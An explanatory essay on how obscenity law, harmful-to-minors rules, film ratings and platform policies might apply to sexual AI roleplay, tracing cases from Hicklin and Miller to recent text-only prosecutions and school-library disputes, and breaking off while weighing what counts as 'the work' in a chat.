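# Applying obscenity law, film ratings and other older content standards to AI-generated text and roleplay

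## What are the older content standards, and what were they written for?

A content standard is a rule that a court, a ratings board or a company uses to decide who may publish, sell or see a piece of material. The oldest such standard for sexual material is obscenity law, which makes it a crime to distribute some of that material. Film ratings, special rules for children and social media companies' own rules came later. Chatbots, which are programs built on large language models, now write all kinds of text on request, including fiction. Some of this fiction is roleplay, in which the user and the model each speak as characters and build a story turn by turn. When the story becomes romantic or sexual, lawmakers and developers need standards for what the model may write. The existing ones were written for novels, magazines, films and photographs.

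### The Miller test

In American law "obscenity" has a narrower meaning than in ordinary speech. It is sexual material that the First Amendment, the constitutional guarantee of free speech, does not protect, so that a state may ban it even for adults. The test for it comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Miller v. California* (1973). Miller had mailed out advertising brochures for four illustrated books and a film. Five of them reached a restaurant in Newport Beach, California, where the manager and his mother opened the envelope and complained to the police. The Court used the case to settle a definition on which its members had disagreed for sixteen years. A work is obscene only if the answer to all three of these questions is yes:

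1. Would the average person, applying the standards of the community today, find that the work, *taken as a whole*, appeals to a prurient interest in sex?
2. Does the work depict or describe sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and does state law specifically define that conduct?
3. Does the work, *taken as a whole*, lack serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value?

The phrase "taken as a whole" appears in the first and third questions but not the second. California's statute at the time defined the legal term "prurient interest" as a shameful or morbid interest in nudity, sex or excretion.

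A work is protected if the answer to any of the three questions is no. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Obscenity and Pornography* points out that most pornography remains lawful for adults in the United States because the Court confined the second question to "hard core" sexual conduct. The test is still good law, and Justice Thomas restated all three parts for the majority in *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025), a U.S. Supreme Court case about age checks on pornography websites.

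### From isolated passages to the whole work

The rule that a judge must look at the whole work was a reaction against an English case, *Regina v. Hicklin* (1868), which concerned a 76-page anti-Catholic pamphlet called *The Confessional Unmasked*. *Unmasking The Confessional Unmasked* (Mullin, 2018) describes the pamphlet as a set of extracts from Catholic manuals of theology, fairly dry in the first half and sexually explicit in the second. Lord Chief Justice Cockburn held that material was obscene if it tended to "deprave or corrupt those whose minds are open to such immoral influences" and who might get hold of it. The publisher's aim of exposing the confessional was no defence. According to an official answer of 1877 in Hansard, the record of British parliamentary debates, the lower-court judge had found half the pamphlet obscene.

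The "Hicklin rule" owes much of its focus on isolated passages, which Cockburn's sentence does not mention, to the American courts that took it up from 1879 onwards. Prosecutors could rest a case on a few passages and their likely effect on the most susceptible reader, usually a young one. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's entry on the test, a defendant could not answer with evidence of literary merit. Theodore Dreiser's *An American Tragedy* and D. H. Lawrence's *Lady Chatterley's Lover* came before the courts under this rule in 1930.

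Lower courts had by then begun to move away from the test. In 1913 one judge doubted that it suited "the morality of the present time". In 1930 an appeals court held that a work's dominant theme had to be considered, and in 1933 the court hearing the case over James Joyce's *Ulysses* asked how the book as a whole would affect a person of average instincts. *United States v. Levine* (1936) weighed a book's merits against its power to arouse. *Do You Know It When You See It?*, a note in the *Texas Law Review*, treats *Levine* as perhaps the most influential step towards the Supreme Court's eventual change of course.

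The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the Hicklin test in *Roth v. United States* (1957). It upheld the conviction of Roth, a New York publisher and bookseller who had mailed an obscene book and obscene circulars, but said that judging material by isolated passages "might well encompass material legitimately treating with sex". Courts were instead to judge the dominant theme of the material taken as a whole, as the average person would see it. The Court also approved the trial judge's instruction that jurors were "not to consider detached or separate portions" in reaching a verdict.

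Seven years later, in *Jacobellis v. Ohio* (1964), the U.S. Supreme Court applied the new rule and reversed a theatre manager's conviction for showing a French film, *Les Amants*. Ohio's objections rested almost entirely on one explicit love scene in the last reel. Justice Brennan's opinion considered the plot, the reviews and the film's wide release as well as the scene, which under Hicklin might have been enough on its own to convict.

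*Miller* kept the whole-work rule but made it easier for prosecutors to prove that a work lacked value. Three justices had proposed in 1966 that a state could ban a book only if it was "utterly without redeeming social value", which the Court in *Miller* thought almost impossible to prove. The Court instead required that the work lack "serious" value. Borrowing from an earlier decision, it remarked that a quotation from Voltaire on the flyleaf will not redeem an otherwise obscene book.

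According to Mullin, the Hicklin test lasted in Britain and Canada until 1959 and in India until 2014. Its vocabulary survived in England, where the 1959 statute included the tendency to deprave and corrupt in its own definition of obscenity, as Ormerod and Laird explain in *Criminal Law*. Because countries use different tests, a text can be obscene in one and lawful in another without either court having misread it.

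### Books first, pictures later

Obscenity law began mostly with written works, though people now tend to associate rules on sexual content with images. *Hicklin* was about a pamphlet, and *Roth* was about a book and some circulars. In the 1966 case, the U.S. Supreme Court reviewed a judgment against *Fanny Hill*, a novel of about 1750. Massachusetts had brought its case against the book itself, not its publisher or distributor. The brochures in *Miller* were mainly pictures, but the California statute's definition of "matter" listed books, magazines, newspapers and other written material before drawings and photographs. On the same day as *Miller*, the U.S. Supreme Court accepted in *Kaplan v. California* that words alone can be obscene.

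Obscenity law always covered pictures as well as writing, however. In 1815 a Pennsylvania court punished men for exhibiting a picture, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Commonwealth v. Sharpless*. A federal tariff law of 1842 barred the import of obscene prints and paintings, and officials used it against a shipment of toys and snuff boxes in *United States v. Three Cases of Toys*. But the doctrine that survives, under which courts judge a work as a whole and consider whether it has serious value, took shape mainly in arguments about print.

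A later standard, "harmful to minors," covers material that is lawful for adults but that a state may keep from children. It comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ginsberg v. New York* (1968), in which a Long Island shop owner had sold magazines with nude pictures to a 16-year-old boy. The magazines were not obscene for adults, but the Court held that New York could adjust the definition of obscenity to the buyer's age. It required the legislature to have a rational basis for believing that such magazines harm the young, not scientific proof. The conviction concerned pictures, but the statute also covered "narrative accounts" of sexual conduct in books and magazines, and it required courts to judge each book or magazine as a whole.

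The current test for material that is obscene to minors, as the U.S. Supreme Court set it out in *Paxton*, adapts each part of the Miller test to minors. Material meets the test if it appeals to their prurient interest, is patently offensive for them, and lacks serious value for them. A state may not use this test to keep the material from adults, though it may require them to prove their age.

The standards written for pictures are newer. Child pornography became a separate category of unprotected speech with *New York v. Ferber* in 1982, according to Teaching American History's *Miller v. California*. American law defines it as visual material and bans it mainly because real children are abused in making it. A prosecutor therefore does not have to show that the material as a whole is obscene.

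Definitions of online pornography determine which websites and apps must check ages or keep certain content away from children. Many have what can be called a text-only exclusion: they cover images and video but not purely written material. The Texas law at issue in *Paxton* is one exception. It covers material that "describes, displays, or depicts" sexual acts, which is broad enough to include prose, but it applies only to commercial websites where such material makes up more than a third of the content.

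A film ratings board watches each film and assigns it an age band based on what appears on screen, the language and the theme. The bands let parents know what to expect, and in some countries cinemas must follow them.

Platform nudity rules determine when a social media company removes, hides or age-restricts what its users upload. Companies wrote them mainly for photographs and videos, so the rules tend to depend on which parts of the body are visible, with exceptions for content such as art or medicine. Unlike obscenity law, they are private terms between a company and its users, and a company may forbid much that a state could not.

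### How a chatbot conversation comes about

In a harmless roleplay, a user might play a passenger on a sailing ship in the 1820s, with the model as the ship's navigator. Before the user types anything, the model has usually been given two texts. One is the system prompt, the app developer's standing instructions, which might tell the model to stay in character, keep romance free of graphic detail, and step out of the story if the user seems distressed. The other is a character description, which gives the navigator a name, a temper, a history and perhaps a few sample lines. Sometimes the company writes this description, but on many roleplay services another user writes it and shares the character with strangers.

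Suppose the user's first message says that the passenger has come on deck and asks to see the chart. The app's software joins the system prompt, the character description and this message into one text and passes it to the model. The model calculates how likely each token in its vocabulary (a token is a word or a piece of one) is to come next. The software picks one token, usually with some randomness, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the calculation again. A reply of a few paragraphs takes several hundred steps.

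Many services also run a filter, often a classifier, which is a second program that labels text as allowed or disallowed under the company's policy. The filter may check the user's message before the model receives it, the reply before the user sees it, or both, and it can block a reply or replace it with a stock message. Even without a filter, the model's training may lead it to decline or to steer the story elsewhere.

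If the reply goes through, the software adds it to the record and sends the whole record back to the model at the next turn. In a very long story, the record becomes too long for the model to take in at once, so the software drops the oldest turns or replaces them with a summary. Some apps also let the user edit a reply, or discard it and ask for another, in which case the discarded version doesn't affect later turns.

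### Four things the older standards did not foresee

The jurors in Roth's trial had a book to read from cover to cover, but a roleplay has no finished text. It may stop after three turns or run for a year, and nobody has to declare it complete. Courts have dealt with unfinished writing before. *A Tendency to Deprave and Corrupt* (Gillers, 2007) opens with the fining of the two women who edited *The Little Review*, a magazine that had printed part of *Ulysses* before Joyce published the book. But an issue of a magazine still has a last page, while a conversation consists only of the turns so far.

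A chatbot's reply usually has one reader, the user who prompted it, and may have no others unless that user shares it. In *Roth*, by contrast, the judge told the jury to consider a publication's effect on "all those whom it is likely to reach", who were the customers of a mail-order business. The brochures in *Miller* reached people who had never asked for them.

That reader is also a co-author, unlike the boy who bought magazines on Long Island, who had no part in writing them. In a roleplay, the user supplies half the dialogue and often most of the plot, and a user who rejects one reply in favour of another is also doing some editing.

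Finally, a model's output differs each time. *Les Amants* played in about a hundred American cities, and a ratings board or judge who had seen it once knew what every audience would see. Suppose a model had just two plausible tokens to choose from at each of a hundred steps. It could then produce 2<sup>100</sup> different replies to a single message, or about 10<sup>30</sup>. No examiner can read them all beforehand, but a developer can test a sample or write a rule that covers future replies.

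## Can words alone be obscene?

In the United States, words alone can be obscene. Writing without pictures loses First Amendment protection if it meets all three parts of the Miller test. In *United States v. Arthur* (2022), the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit upheld a website owner's convictions over stories that other people had written. Techdirt's *Court Finds Fantasy Stories Obscene* calls obscenity prosecutions over purely written fiction "very rare". The best-known ones since 2000 all concerned writing about the sexual abuse of children, because American child pornography law covers only pictures, so a prosecutor who objects to a story about an imaginary child has to show that the story is obscene.

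### A book with no pictures

On 14 May 1969 an undercover police officer went into the Peek-A-Boo Bookstore, an "adult" bookstore in Los Angeles, and asked whether it had any good sexy books. The owner, Kaplan, recommended one, read him a sample paragraph and sold him the book. The book had a plain cover and no illustrations. The jury at Kaplan's trial heard the entire book read aloud before convicting him of a misdemeanour.

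His appeal led to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Kaplan v. California* (1973), in which five of the nine justices held that words alone can be obscene. Chief Justice Burger pointed out that the Court had not distinguished between media when it put obscenity outside the First Amendment in *Roth*, and that it had since applied similar standards to films, photographs and books. He conceded that people react differently to restraints on the printed word than to restraints on explicit pictures, and that a book has "a different and preferred place in our hierarchy of values". But he thought that this preference gave way when the book's contents were obscene.

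Burger also treated the durability of print as a reason to regulate it. People pass books on, so an obscene one may reach "the impressionable young" and go on affecting readers for years. In his view, a state could act on that possibility without waiting for experts to prove harm, and could ban the sale even to consenting adults. The evidence for this was slight. For the effect on the young, Burger's footnote cited a minority report from the 1970 federal Commission on Obscenity and Pornography. The commission's majority had recommended repealing the laws against selling such material to adults.

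Kaplan's book was also easy to condemn because it had no serious chapters to weigh against the explicit ones. Burger described it as a string of repetitive sexual descriptions with "only the most tenuous 'plot'", and said that a reader who sampled every fifth, tenth or twentieth page would find the same thing each time. Before this case, the Court had held books obscene only once since *Roth*, in *Mishkin v. New York* (1966), where most of the books were illustrated. It had regularly reversed convictions over others.

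The justices vacated the judgment against Kaplan so that the California court could reconsider his conviction under the Miller test, which they had announced the same day. The state court upheld the conviction again, and in *Kaplan v. California* (1974) the U.S. Supreme Court refused to hear a further appeal, with three justices dissenting. *US v. Dwight Whorley* (2008), a ruling on obscene e-mails by the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, wrongly reports that the justices affirmed Kaplan's conviction, but the mistake doesn't affect the holding about words.

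In *Kaplan*, the prosecution's expert on the book was a police officer from the vice squad. The Court ruled that prosecutors need no expert once the jury has the book itself, but said the defence "should be free to introduce appropriate expert testimony". Half a century later, that passage on defence experts became the main point of dispute in *Arthur*.

### The case for sparing the written word

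Two official inquiries, one British and one American, took the intuition that Burger had conceded and drew a different conclusion from it.

In 1977 the British government appointed the Committee on Obscenity and Film Censorship, usually called the Williams Committee after its chair, the philosopher Bernard Williams. The committee, which reported in 1979, presumed that the law should suppress only what harms someone, and then asked what kinds of harm sexual material does. It recommended banning photographs and films whose making involved sexually exploiting children or physically injuring the people shown. It would have let shops sell other pictures that reasonable people would find offensive, but only in separate premises and to adults who had been warned what was inside.

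The Committee would have left the printed word entirely free. It considered text by its nature not immediately offensive, because a passer-by takes in a photograph at a glance but must choose to read a page. Writing about an act also does not require anyone to undergo it. The Committee added that print is especially important for conveying ideas, but its proposal covered all books, whatever their merit. Parliament never enacted the scheme, and the Obscene Publications Act 1959 still covers writing.

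The US Attorney General's Commission on Pornography, known as the Meese Commission after Attorney General Edwin Meese, had a very different outlook. Its 1986 report called for more vigorous enforcement of obscenity law. Yet many of the commissioners thought prosecutors should generally leave purely printed material alone, though they accepted that a text could be obscene under *Kaplan*. The commissioners reasoned that a page without photographs seems to demand more real thought from the reader and to provoke less of a reflex. They distinguished reading a book from looking at pictures, even pictures in a book, and gave weight to the place of the written word in civilisation.

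Williams's points about offence and injury apply to chatbots almost unchanged, since a reply appears on the screen of the person who asked for it and no actor or model has to perform the scene. The Meese argument is less useful here because it relies on the psychological claim that reading demands thought. The book in *Kaplan* already fitted that claim poorly, since it is hard to see what thought it demanded. The claim may be weaker still when a character answers the reader directly within seconds.

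Neither inquiry changed American law, but Congress and the courts did set different rules for pictures and text where children are concerned, for a reason close to Williams's.

### Why child pornography is a visual category

Paul Ferber, a Manhattan bookseller, sold an undercover officer two films showing young boys in sexual acts. The jury acquitted him of the charges that required the films to be obscene but convicted him under a statute with no such requirement. In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), the Supreme Court upheld that statute, making child pornography a category of unprotected speech separate from obscenity.

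Its reasons concerned the child in front of the camera. Judge Gregory summarizes them from the opinion in his partial dissent in the Fourth Circuit case *Whorley*. The state has an interest of "surpassing importance" in preventing the sexual exploitation of children. Distributing the films is closely linked to the abuse because it gives people a financial motive to make more. Such performances have very modest value at best.

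Because the wrong lies in making the material, a prosecutor does not have to prove, as in an obscenity case, that it appeals to the prurient interest of the average person or is patently offensive, and "the material at issue need not be considered as a whole". Artistic merit does not protect the material either. The Court observed that it makes no difference to an abused child whether the resulting film has literary or social value. Justice Brennan, who agreed with the result, would have protected depictions with serious literary, artistic, scientific or medical value.

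The same reasoning limits the category, because a novelist can invent a child and an assault without involving a real child. The justices confined the category to live performances and photographs or other visual reproductions of them, and said that descriptions that are not otherwise obscene keep their First Amendment protection.

In 1996 Congress extended the definition of child pornography to any image that "appears to be" of a minor, including computer-generated pictures and films with adult actors who looked young. The Supreme Court struck down the extension in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), saying that such material "creates no victims by its production". The government argued that the images would stimulate paedophiles' desires and encourage them to act on them. The Court replied that "the mere tendency of speech to encourage unlawful acts" was not a sufficient reason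 to ban it. The Court also worried that the ban would cover too much because it did not require a work to be judged as a whole, and noted that teenage sexuality is a theme of *Romeo and Juliet*.

The current definition of child pornography, which the Fifth Circuit quotes in *Arthur*, begins with "any visual depiction". It covers images made with a real minor, digital images indistinguishable from those of a real minor, and images altered so that an identifiable minor appears in them. Prose fits none of these descriptions. The trial judge in *Arthur* nevertheless treated the charged material, including the stories, as child pornography, and for that reason refused to let the defence have copies. On appeal, both sides agreed that the judge had been wrong.

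To prosecute fictional text that depicts a child sexually, prosecutors must rely on obscenity law and satisfy all three parts of the Miller test. They would not need to prove any of the three if the same scene were filmed with a real child.

### How the federal statutes divide

Congress responded to *Free Speech Coalition* in 2003 with a new section of the criminal code, 18 U.S.C. 1466A. Its main provision covers an obscene "visual depiction of any kind, including a drawing, cartoon, sculpture or painting" that shows a minor in sexually explicit conduct. Because the image must be obscene, the minor need not be real. The Eighth Circuit applied this rule to anime-style drawings in *United States v. Eddie Seaton* in 2025. Section 1466A doesn't apply to a written story, however explicit, because a story is not a visual depiction.

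The older sections, 1461 to 1466, deal with obscene matter in general. Section 1461 covers the mail, section 1464 covers obscene language on the radio, and section 1465 covers transport for sale. Section 1466 punishes being in the business of selling or transferring obscene matter. Prosecutors have used section 1462 more than the others against online fiction. It forbids people to send any obscene "book, pamphlet, picture, motion-picture film, paper, letter, writing, print" across state lines or knowingly to receive one. Congress has added the "interactive computer service" to the section's list of carriers, so the section also applies to the internet.

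In *Arthur*, each count over a drawing carried a maximum of twenty years in prison, and each count over a story a maximum of five. All these offences concern making, moving or selling obscene material, or having it for those purposes, except for a possession offence in section 1466A. *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) protects possessing obscenity at home, and the government has asked the Seventh Circuit to decide how far that protection extends to AI-generated images.

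### Four prosecutions over text

Karen Fletcher, of Donora, Pennsylvania, ran a website of stories about the abuse and murder of children. *Donora Woman Charged with Distributing Obscene Matter on the Internet* (US Attorney's Office, 2006) announced six counts against her under section 1462. *A Plea Is Entered in an Obscenity Prosecution* (Hilden, 2008) reports that the site had 29 subscribers, who each paid ten dollars. It also reports that Fletcher said she had drawn the stories from her own abuse as a child and wrote them as therapy.

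No court decided whether Fletcher's stories were obscene. She pleaded guilty to all six counts in August 2008, and the judge sentenced her to five years' probation and ordered her to forfeit computer equipment, according to the Department of Justice's *Pennsylvania Woman Pleads Guilty and Is Sentenced on Obscenity Charges* (2008). Pittsburgh City Paper's *The Next Chapter* adds that the sentence included six months of house arrest and a $1,000 fine. Robert Richards, of the Pennsylvania Center for the First Amendment, argues there that the prosecution went far beyond what the obscenity statutes were meant to do. Hilden also questioned whether the government should prosecute words as obscenity at all.

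Dwight Whorley's case did reach an appeals court, and its facts come closest to a private chat. Whorley, who had an earlier conviction for downloading child pornography, used a computer at a Virginia state employment office in 2004. A jury convicted him on 74 counts. Most concerned cartoons and photographs, but twenty concerned e-mails without images or attachments, in which he and other adults exchanged sexual fantasies about imaginary children. His twenty-year sentence covered all the counts, so we can't tell from it what sentence the e-mails alone would have brought.

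Whorley argued on appeal that text alone cannot be obscene. The Fourth Circuit rejected this in a few paragraphs, saying that he had cited no authority and that definitions of obscenity had never depended on the medium. Stanford CIS (2009), the university's Center for Internet and Society, notes that the court upheld these convictions without analysing the e-mails for artistic or literary merit. It did not do so because Whorley had never claimed that the e-mails passed the Miller test, as Judge Jones wrote in a concurrence in which he admitted to "some disquiet". The judgment is good authority that a private message can be obscene, but it gives little guidance on how a court should assess one.

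Judge Gregory would have reversed the e-mail convictions, and asked whether Nabokov could have been convicted for e-mailing excerpts from *Lolita*. Whorley then asked the full Fourth Circuit to rehear the case. In *US v. Dwight Whorley* (2009), ten judges voted against rehearing and only Gregory voted for it. His dissent combined *Stanley* with *Free Speech Coalition* to argue that, because nobody had sold the e-mails and no child had been harmed in making them, the government's only remaining interest was in controlling what adults think. He added that people now use their inboxes to keep what an earlier judge had called the "memorabilia" of their thoughts and dreams.

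Judge Niemeyer replied that if the First Amendment protects expression in every form, then obscenity must be unprotected in every form too. His argument follows from *Kaplan* but doesn't answer Gregory's point about the state's interest, because *Kaplan* was based on a shop's sale of books that might reach young people. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2010.

Frank McCoy published more than 200 stories, which he had written or edited, on a website he ran from his home in Minnesota. Prosecutors charged him in Georgia with a single count under section 1462. According to the US District Court for the Middle District of Georgia, the indictment alleged that he had sent links into that district and elsewhere, and that the stories were downloaded there through those links. A judge tried the case without a jury and found the stories obscene. The Eleventh Circuit affirmed the conviction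 in 2015.

*Arthur* is the largest of these cases and the one in which the judges looked hardest at the writing. From the 1990s until 2019 Thomas Arthur ran a website with over 25,000 erotic stories by several thousand authors. Many, though not all, depicted the rape or murder of children. Some were free to read, but full access required a subscription. Federal prosecutors charged him on nine counts:

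| Counts | Material | Statute | After the 2022 appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One drawing used as an author's profile picture | 1466A | Reversed |
| 2 to 6 | Five stories by other authors | 1462 | Affirmed |
| 7 | The business of selling obscene matter, based partly on two stories by Arthur | 1466 | Affirmed |
| 8 and 9 | Two further profile drawings | 1466A | Affirmed |

A jury had found him guilty on all nine counts, and the trial judge had sentenced him to forty years. Half of that was for the drawing in Count 1, so the appeals court sent the case back for a new sentence.

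The jurors heard no expert on literary value or anything else relevant to the Miller test. Arthur had one witness, David Ley, a clinical psychologist and sex therapist. Ley proposed to compare the stories, and the devices their authors used, with accepted works of literature, and to cite published studies on the scientific and clinical uses of accounts of sexual abuse. The judge excluded him minutes before the trial began, finding him unqualified and his method unreliable. Arthur's lawyer protested that Ley was "our entire case".

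The Fifth Circuit held that excluding Ley's testimony was wrong on both grounds. Ley did not need a degree in literature, since his decades of clinical work and a book on pornography had given him relevant knowledge. The court also said that comparing a disputed text with works of recognised merit was a logical way to judge whether a reasonable person would find merit in it. But two of the three judges held the error harmless because they were certain that the comparison would have persuaded no juror. They also reasoned that a study of such stories may have scientific value without giving the stories any.

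Appeals courts must decide for themselves whether material is obscene, and the majority did so here. The stories described violent sexual acts "and almost nothing else". Arthur had cited *Lolita* and *The Color Purple*, and the court answered with the phrase from *Kaplan* about a tenuous plot. It reversed on Count 1 because the drawing at issue, a plain pencil or charcoal sketch of an adolescent alone, showed no violence or coercion and was not patently offensive. The government had argued at the hearing that any drawing of its kind was a felony, a position the judges called untenable.

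Judge Dennis agreed about the drawing but would have ordered a new trial on everything else. He argued that jurors can see for themselves that a text is repellent, but not whether clinical research has found a use for it. Ley had been ready to testify that such stories help some patients and may make them less likely to offend. The prosecution's only evidence on serious value was the material itself, so the defence had no witness to cross-examine and, without Ley, no evidence of its own. Dennis's argument is stronger on procedure. The majority complained that it had to apply the first two parts of the test with "virtually no adversarial development" from either side. *Arthur* shows that a court will uphold convictions for extreme text with little narrative, but it is weaker evidence of how a court would treat a text with a real plot and a competent witness to support it.

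In January 2023, Arthur's lawyer asked the Supreme Court to review the case, stressing that the stories were text only (Haygood, 2023, *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*). The Court did not take the case. The Fifth Circuit decided a second appeal, which followed the remand, in *United States v. Arthur* (2024).

None of the four cases was about writing that depicts sex between adult characters. The law would allow such a prosecution, since *Kaplan* concerned a book of that general kind, but federal prosecutors have shown little interest in bringing one.

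### Countries that cover writing about minors directly

Canadian prosecutors can treat some sexual writing about minors as child pornography without proving that it is obscene. The criminal code has included writing in its definition of child pornography since 1993, at first only where the text "advocates or counsels" sexual activity with a minor that would be a crime. In *R v Sharpe* (2001), a case about photographs and a collection of stories, the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the ban on possession but read the clause on writing narrowly. The text had to do more than describe a crime; viewed objectively, it had to send the message that sex with children can and should be pursued, which *Lolita* does not.

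The judges also created an exception for material that a person makes alone and keeps strictly for personal use, which covers a diary more clearly than a dialogue. They interpreted the defence of artistic merit generously, holding that any objectively established artistic value was enough, however small. When Sharpe went back to trial in 2002, the judge convicted him over the photographs and acquitted him over the stories.

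Parliament responded in 2005 by extending the definition to writing whose dominant characteristic is the description, for a sexual purpose, of unlawful sexual activity with a minor. It also replaced the artistic-merit defence with a narrower one. Quebec prosecutors used the new wording to charge Yvan Godbout, a horror novelist whose retelling of *Hansel and Gretel* includes a scene in which a father abuses his daughter. In 2020 the Quebec Superior Court acquitted him and ruled that the extended wording violated freedom of expression, but its decision does not bind courts in other provinces. Sharpe and Godbout suggest that a law covering text directly soon raises the same questions about purpose and merit that American juries consider under the Miller test.

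New South Wales, in Australia, goes further. Mondaq's *What is the Meaning of Child Abuse Material* explains that the state's definition covers material "depicting or describing" certain things, including sexual activity involving a child, in a way that reasonable people would regard as offensive in all the circumstances. The statute also covers a person who appears to be a child or whom the material implies to be one. The court considers literary merit when deciding whether the material is offensive, but literary merit does not protect a work on its own, as serious value does under *Miller*.

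In February 2026 an Australian magistrate, Bree Chisholm, found the Sydney author Lauren Mastrosa guilty of producing, possessing and distributing child abuse material over her novel *Daddy's Little Toy*, although its central character is 18. In the story, the character plays the part of a toddler with an older man. Mastrosa released the book to a few advance readers in March 2025, and police arrested her that month after a complaint. 1News' *Sydney author penned 'offensive' child abuse novel, court finds* (2026) quotes a description of the novel as "undeniably offensive", and The Independent's *Australian court rules that 'undeniably offensive' erotic novel constitutes child sex abuse* reports the finding that it "sexually objectifies children".

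The court ruled against the book despite the character's stated age. Bolza reports in *Author Lauren Ashley Mastrosa, who wrote under pen name Tori Woods* that Chisholm held that the description "creates the visual image in one's mind" of a man engaging in sexual activity with a young child. An American court could not reason this way under *Ferber*, which requires an actual picture involving a real child. It would have to apply the Miller test to the novel as a whole. The ruling also matters for roleplay, because one adult character in Mastrosa's plot pretends to be a child with another adult, and the court considered what the prose evoked instead of the character's declared age.

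The maximum penalty was ten years in prison. In April 2026 Chisholm imposed an 18-month community corrections order, which Mastrosa serves outside prison, and the conviction put her on the state's Child Protection Register for eight years. She immediately appealed against the conviction and sentence. 1News' *Charity worker appeals conviction over child abuse book* (2026) reported that the District Court at Parramatta would hear the appeal in June 2026.

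## What counts as "the work" when the text is a conversation?

An American court trying a novel like Mastrosa's would know what to read, because a novel has a first and a last page. The whole-work rule needs such a boundary, since two of the Miller test's three questions concern the work "taken as a whole" and their answers can depend on how much text the court reads. The text a rule is applied to can be called the unit of assessment. In a roleplay, it could be a single reply or a year of messages. The nearest precedents concern a newspaper, websites and school library books.

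### How courts have drawn the boundary before

Kois published *Kaleidoscope*, an underground newspaper in Wisconsin. In May 1968 it reported the arrest of one of its photographers for possessing obscene material. Next to the report it ran two small pictures of a nude couple embracing, which it called "similar" to the ones at issue in the arrest. The August issue had a two-page spread of eleven poems, including "Sex Poem", a frank account of intercourse. A Wisconsin court convicted Kois on one count for the pictures and another for the poem, sentenced him to two consecutive one-year terms and fined him $1,000 on each count.

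In *Kois v. Wisconsin* (1972), decided a year before *Miller*, the U.S. Supreme Court reversed both convictions. It did not decide whether Wisconsin could have banned the pictures by themselves, because in the newspaper they were "rationally related" to an article that the First Amendment clearly protected. It considered the poem's content and its place among other poems, and found "some of the earmarks of an attempt at serious art", though it thought many readers would find the attempt a failure. The Court read the pictures with their article and the poem with its spread, but did not weigh either against the rest of the issue. Justice Douglas agreed with the result but thought that judges had no workable way to examine a newspaper's themes, and that Wisconsin had used a vague law to try to put a radical paper out of business.

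The same problem came up with websites under the Child Online Protection Act of 1998 (COPA), which penalised commercial web publishers for giving minors access to material harmful to them. When a challenge to the law reached the Supreme Court in 2002, Justice Kennedy asked what "as a whole" could mean when "everything on the Web is connected to everything else". The whole might be one image, a page, a site of many pages or a group of linked sites.

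The Third Circuit's *American Civil Liberties Union v. Ashcroft* (2003) took up this question. The Child Online Protection Act (COPA) covered "any communication, picture, image file, article, recording, writing", and the court concluded that Congress meant each item to be judged on its own. It held that this violated the First Amendment, which requires material to be judged in context. The court said a sexual image might have no prurient appeal in a collection of Renaissance art. It also said the publisher of a medical website could face prosecution over a regular column on sexual matters, even if the column made up a minute part of the site.

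The Third Circuit rejected the smallest unit but did not choose among Kennedy's larger ones. In 2004 the Supreme Court left the injunction against COPA in place for reasons unrelated to the unit. COPA covered only publicly accessible files on the Web, so it would not have applied to a private chat. But if a legislature copied its wording into a law on chatbots, every reply would be a "communication" and therefore a separate work.

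Florida went further in 2023 with a law that let a parent or local resident object to any school library book that "describes sexual conduct", apart from materials for certain courses. The school had to remove the book within five school days and keep it off the shelves until the district ruled on the objection. Before the law, according to a school media specialist, staff had evaluated such books as a whole under the state's harmful-to-minors rule. Publishers, authors and parents sued.

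In *Penguin Random House LLC v. Gibson* (2025), Judge Carlos Mendoza of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida held the provision unconstitutional because a single sentence could get a book removed, whatever the value of the rest. Schools had removed *The Color Purple*, *Slaughterhouse-Five* and *The Handmaid's Tale*, among others. He reasoned that because Florida already barred material harmful to minors, the new wording could only add books that were not obscene even for minors. He also found it unclear whether a sentence saying two characters "spent the night together" would count. He kept a separate ban on "pornographic" books by reading the word as a synonym for "harmful to minors", a standard that requires judging each book as a whole.

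Florida appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. Writing on behalf of 21 states in *Brief of Amici Curiae*, Arkansas's Griffin and Patterson (2025) urged the court to reverse. At the hearing on 22 April 2026, Florida argued that choosing books for a school library is the government's own speech. It accepted that this would allow the removal of an award-winning book over one sentence, according to Bloomberg Law's *Book Removal Is ‘Government Speech,’ Florida Tells 11th Circuit* (2026). Caulder (2026), in *11th Circ. Mulls Whether High Court Ruling Backs Book Ban*, reports that two judges hinted that the 1988 Supreme Court decision Florida relied on might not directly apply. No ruling had been reported by early December 2026.

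Iowa has had more success with a similar law against school library books that contain "descriptions or visual depictions of a sex act". On 6 April, a unanimous Eighth Circuit panel lifted an injunction against the law in an opinion by Judge Erickson (2026). The publishers have asked the full court to rehear the case, according to *PRH, Iowa Safe Schools Petition Appeals Court* (op de Beeck, 2026). The panel treated a school's choice of library books as school-sponsored speech, so a win on this ground shows that a state may choose its own schools' books but doesn't show that it may judge a private company's chatbot by single sentences.

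### Six possible boundaries in a chat

The smallest practical unit in a chat is the turn. A reply is already complete when the software has to decide whether to show it, and nobody has to read the user's other messages to judge it. American prosecutors have already used a unit of about this size: the twenty e-mail counts against Whorley concerned individual messages from longer exchanges. But judging a turn alone repeats the Hicklin rule's practice of judging isolated passages. Someone who reads only one turn can also miss facts that make the text worse. If the user gave a character's age as fifteen at turn 5, a person who reads only turn 90 may take the character for an adult.

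A scene, a run of turns set in one place and time, usually has enough context to show who the characters are and why they are together. It is the closest thing in a roleplay to the article or the spread of poems in *Kois*. Unlike a newspaper article, it has no headline to mark where it begins, so whoever picks the first turn can change the result. The Supreme Court has also warned against judging a scene alone. It said in *Free Speech Coalition*, in a passage the Third Circuit quoted, that a work does not become obscene because of an explicit scene that is "part of the narrative", even if the scene would be offensive in isolation.

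If the work is a session, which runs from when the user opens the app until they leave, identifying it takes no literary judgement because the company's records show the times. A session also resembles an instalment of a serial, which people read separately from the rest. But its boundaries depend on the user's schedule. The same story would count as one work if a user wrote it in a single afternoon session, and as seven if another user wrote it in daily sessions over a week.

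The full history with one character is the closest match for a book. It contains the plot and the development of the characters, and the user who helped to write it would probably call it "the story". But some users return to the same character for unrelated stories, or for help with a recipe, and then the history is more like a collection of separate works. The model may also be working without the full history, because once the software has dropped or summarised the oldest turns, the complete text exists only in the company's records.

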